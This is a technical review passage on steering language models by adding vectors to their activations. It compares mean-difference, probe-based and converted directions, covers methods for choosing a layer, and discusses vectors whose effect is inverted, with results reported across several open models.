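Shafran and Geva measured the three factors at five depths in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4.1 mini wrote neutral sentences and sentences that each expressed one of 50 concepts, such as trust or geographic locations. For each concept, they used the tokens that appeared in its sentences but never in the neutral ones. These tokens probably include many words that have little to do with the concept.

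The models responded strongly to only a few directions. The effective number was 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions, and it was lower in the early layers. For vectors of equal length, mean differences had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes and 90.4% more than random directions. A probe may rely on directions that help cancel noise in its score, and the later layers may not respond to those directions.

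The context also limits what steering can do. As long as the text stayed fairly fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the most likely 2.5% of the vocabulary. The same was true of random directions, so the limit doesn't come from a poor choice of vector. The limit is loose, though, because that 2.5% is thousands of tokens in a modern vocabulary.

Shafran and Geva computed the locally best direction for a concept in several texts and found that it varied greatly. In most models, directions for the same concept from different texts had cosine similarities below 0.2. A direction from one text kept at most 40% of its alignment in another, and less than 10% in early layers. These figures may exaggerate the variation, because the computation inverts a nearly singular matrix, which amplifies small differences between texts. A mean-difference direction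 may transfer better because it averages over many texts.

They then added mean differences in 16,000 web texts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could make steering suppress the concept. The formula guarantees this pattern for very small pushes, and the experiment shows it in actual steering too.

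The effect of steering also depends on the position where the direction is added. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the final position had the highest capacity, but adding the direction for green there had an alignment of only 0.14. At the earlier word "green", the alignment was 0.88 and the predicted effect on the next word was 3.2 times as large. In longer texts, steering only the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect scored higher than steering the same number of random positions in 19 of 20 settings. The score, which combined fluency with the presence of the concept, rose by 44% on average.

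### Reading and writing directions at every layer

The square of the capacity is vᵀSv, where S = JᵀFJ is a sensitivity matrix. The matrix F = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the Jacobian of the softmax, which converts small changes in the logits into changes in probability. At the last layer, h is the context embedding λ and the logits are Uλ, where the rows of U are the unembedding vectors γ(y). So J = U, and

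S = UᵀFU = Σ p(y)γ(y)γ(y)ᵀ − E[γ]E[γ]ᵀ = Cov[γ | λ].

Dual steering uses this covariance to convert a probe into a step. The matrix S plays the same role in earlier layers, where ½vᵀSv approximates the KL divergence that a small push v causes.

Wang and colleagues use S to steer middle layers in *FishBack*. Let B be the Jacobian from h to the context embedding, so that J = UB and S = BᵀCov[γ | λ]B. A push v in h changes the score of an output probe β by about βᵀBv, which is the dot product of v with Bᵀβ. Therefore, Bᵀβ is the local reading direction. They prove that the push with the least KL divergence for a given change in the score lies along

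S⁻¹Bᵀβ,

with a pseudo-inverse if S has no inverse. When B is invertible, this equals B⁻¹Cov[γ | λ]⁻¹β, the vector that the remaining layers turn into the output-layer writing direction. At the last layer, B is the identity, and the result is the first step of dual steering.

So a local version of the relation between probe and steering directions holds at every layer. But B and the prediction both change with the text, so no single pair of directions works for all texts.

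Wang and colleagues tested the method on three changes of verb form, from "run" to "runs", "running" and "ran". They recomputed the direction as they steered, but held B fixed in the two larger models to save time. They compared methods at the same probability of the target form. The table shows the median ratio of each alternative's off-target KL divergence to that of the converted direction. The brackets show the share of cases in which the converted direction had the lower divergence. The results for the larger models come from early and middle layers.

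| Alternative | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 1.42 (69%) | 2.22 (69%) | 1.77 (71%) |
| Local reading direction, Bᵀβ | 1.30 (80%) | 1.79 (70%) | 2.45 (87%) |
| Best of five other methods in each case | 1.25 (64%) | 1.64 (64%) | 1.49 (67%) |

The second row reports the closest published test of whether converting a reading direction into a writing direction helps. Both versions use the same probe and procedure and differ only in whether they use S. The conversion clearly reduced side effects, although the mean difference still did better in roughly 30% of cases. About three quarters of the way through the larger models, the benefit was no longer statistically significant. The comparison excludes cases where either method failed to reach the target, and results on three verb forms are weak evidence about concepts such as truthfulness.

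Picozzi also finds that the benefit of conversion depends on depth. It helps most in early to middle layers, where S is most uneven, and less towards the output. Before steering, he computed how much more KL divergence the unconverted direction should cause than the converted one for the same effect. Across 3,515 measurements in 11 models, the median ratio of actual to predicted increase was 0.967. S can therefore be used to estimate in advance whether conversion is worthwhile.

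He also tested whether one vector can work on several texts. He computed the vectors from four prompts, averaged S over four others, and applied the vectors to eight new prompts. The average effect was in the intended direction in all 24 settings, which covered truthfulness and not flattering the user. So the dependence on context doesn't rule out a fixed steering vector, at least among similar prompts.

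### Removing the part of a probe that does nothing

A trained probe can have components along directions to which the model hardly responds. Shafran and Geva removed these components by averaging S over many texts, keeping its 128 most influential directions, and training a probe only within the subspace they span. The median steering score rose by 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. These "causal probes" often steered about as well as the mean difference.

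Restricting the trained probe to directions that influence the output is different from multiplying it by S⁻¹. Suppose S is diagonal with entries 4 and 0.01, the true local reading direction is (1, 0), and the trained probe is (1, 1) because the second entry helps it detect the concept. Multiplying the probe by S⁻¹ gives (0.25, 100), which points almost entirely in the direction that barely affects the output. Restricting the probe to the influential direction gives (1, 0). *FishBack* avoids the problem by starting from a probe at the output and carrying it back through the layers, which removes directions that don't affect the output.

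Conversion by S⁻¹ therefore works only if the reading direction is right, and a probe's high accuracy in a middle layer doesn't guarantee that. This may be why Sadeghi and Becker found that moving a trained probe towards the mean difference helps.

### Perfect detection of invented countries

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, contrast two behaviours of Gemma 2-2B. One is that the model always wrapped its answer in a code block when asked for JSON, a data format. They subtracted the unembedding vector of the marker that starts a code block from that of the opening brace. The resulting direction could detect which format the model was about to use. Adding it at layers 20 to 25 of 26 removed the code block from every answer, and the answers stayed correct. None of 100 random directions had this effect.

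This fits the output-layer theory, in which adding the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors always raises the log-odds of the first token over the second. The behaviour also depended entirely on the choice between two tokens, and few concepts can be reduced to such a choice.

The second behaviour was making up answers to questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", which the model did about 70% of the time. A linear probe separated invented from real entities perfectly from layer 5 onwards (AUROC 1.000). The mean difference also separated them perfectly, but adding it made the model refuse less often.

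The choice of labels may explain part of this failure. The labels record whether the entity exists, whereas steering was meant to change how the model responds to it. Since the model usually makes up an answer about an invented country, moving a state towards "invented" doesn't necessarily move it towards refusal. A mean difference between refused and made-up answers would have been a fairer test.

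Galeone and colleagues also built two directions by hand from unembedding vectors. The detector contrasts cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "Paris", and the refusal direction contrasts words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes". Adding the detector steered to some extent, reducing made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. The detector's cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models.

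They interpret this small but stable cosine as a property of language models, but the word lists overlap. Both directions favour "I" and disfavour "The", while one favours "It" and the other disfavours it. If all the token vectors were orthogonal and equally long, these overlaps alone would give a cosine of 0.11. The stability may come largely from using the same lists in every model.

The cosine did not predict whether steering would work. Format was easy to steer, yet a detector computed from hidden states was nearly orthogonal to the unembedding difference that controlled format. Gemma 2-9B had almost the same cosine as the 2B model but resisted the steering that had worked on the 2B model. Llama-3.2-1B had a cosine of 0.20 and refused prompts about the invented entities without any steering.

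The two behaviours differed in whether the direction that controlled the behaviour could also detect it. The direction that controlled format detected it with an AUROC close to 1, while the refusal direction detected invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. This is only a hypothesis, since it rests on two behaviours.

Steering with the detector rotated 15 degrees towards the refusal direction increased refusals, but the rotation itself may have contributed little. On new questions, refusals rose from 40% without steering to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. This test did not include the unrotated detector. In a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the unrotated detector led to 85% refusals and the rotated one to 90%, a difference of one question.

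Some properties may be detectable but impossible to produce by steering. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried to steer looped models, which reuse the same layers several times, towards correct answers. It tested seven kinds of direction, including a probe and the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. None consistently improved success on new questions, although steering did affect the output. The evaluations were small, but the failure is unsurprising because a vector that marks answers as correct need not contain the fact the model is missing.

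### Which layer can you steer?

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to predict the effect of steering with mean differences. The logit lens applies the unembedding table to a middle-layer state as if it were the final one, and its accuracy is the share of prompts for which the correct answer is then the most likely token. Billa compared this accuracy with how much steering raised the probability of a target token, for 24 concepts with two possible answers each. The rank correlation between the highest logit-lens accuracy and the largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

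Logit-lens accuracy also helps to choose a layer. In Gemma-2-2B, steering from London towards Paris worked at layer 22 of 26, where the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". Steering had no effect at layer 13, where logit-lens accuracy was zero. A trained probe would not have helped with the choice, because its accuracy was above 93% at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

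The logit lens is most accurate near the output because it ignores how the remaining layers change a push. Steering near the output may suit concepts that a single next word expresses, but Sadeghi and Becker could hardly steer truthfulness there. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues point out in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) that the method needs a known correct token, which behaviours such as flattering the user don't have.

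High logit-lens accuracy does not guarantee that steering will work either. For gender, accuracy was 0.50, but steering raised the target word's probability by only 0.012. Billa suggests that the word's starting probability of about 0.4 left little room for improvement, but responsiveness at 0.4 is √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49, almost its maximum of 0.5. If that probability was typical of the prompts, the vector must have lacked capacity or alignment.

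Hundia and colleagues ranked layers by d′, the separation of the two classes along the mean difference. They tested five behaviours in three models, choosing from 22 layers. In multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement, and the best of the top three layers achieved 97%. In open-ended text, the best of the top three achieved 90% to 100%, depending on which states they used to compute the vector. Testing only the top three layers reduced the number of steering runs from 110 to 15.

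Detection can help you choose a layer to steer if you measure it along the vector you intend to add, but this doesn't always work. For flattery in Llama-3.1-8B, steering at the layers chosen this way lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82, whereas steering at the best layer raised it to 0.88. In open-ended text, a hidden state's position along the mean difference also did not reliably predict whether steering would succeed on that example. *Where to Steer* (2026) accounts for differences between examples by training a predictor to choose the layer for each input.

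### Vectors that steer backwards

Even a mean difference that detects a concept well can reliably suppress it when added to a model's activations. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such vectors in the outputs of attention heads. They steered heads one at a time in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, for five concepts including truthfulness, refusal and wealth-seeking. Every combination of model and concept, 15 in all, had heads with this inverted effect. In one Qwen head, the mean difference detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but the more of it they added, the fewer wealth-seeking answers the model chose.

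A simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose the log-odds of the concept change by −1 for each unit of head A's output and by +3 for each unit of head B's. Texts with the concept have 2 more units in head A and 1 more in head B, so the log-odds rise by −2 + 3 = 1. Both heads detect the concept, but adding head A's mean difference alone lowers the log-odds by 2, because it leaves out the increase in head B that normally outweighs it. Torop and colleagues don't claim to know the actual mechanism.

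One way to find the right sign for a steering vector is to add it at several strengths and check whether concept scores rise or fall in later heads that also detect the concept. The average slope is called the "spoof score", and a negative value means that the vector should be subtracted instead of added. The test uses the model's states just before it answers, so it doesn't require generating or grading any text.

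Torop and colleagues tested the score on 45 inverted vectors and 45 normal ones. It separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.91, and its sign was right in 81% of cases. They had chosen three of each kind per combination, favouring those with large effects, so the results don't show how common inverted heads are, and the test may be less accurate for heads with weaker effects.

They then applied it to *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li and colleagues' method of steering the heads that detect a concept best. Flipping the vectors with negative scores improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen. In Gemma, steering toward truthfulness with the original method left the score at 0.71, and steering away from it raised the score to 0.75. With the flips, the scores were 0.82 and 0.65, respectively.

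A mean difference therefore doesn't guarantee even the right sign, because the remaining layers determine what happens when you add it.
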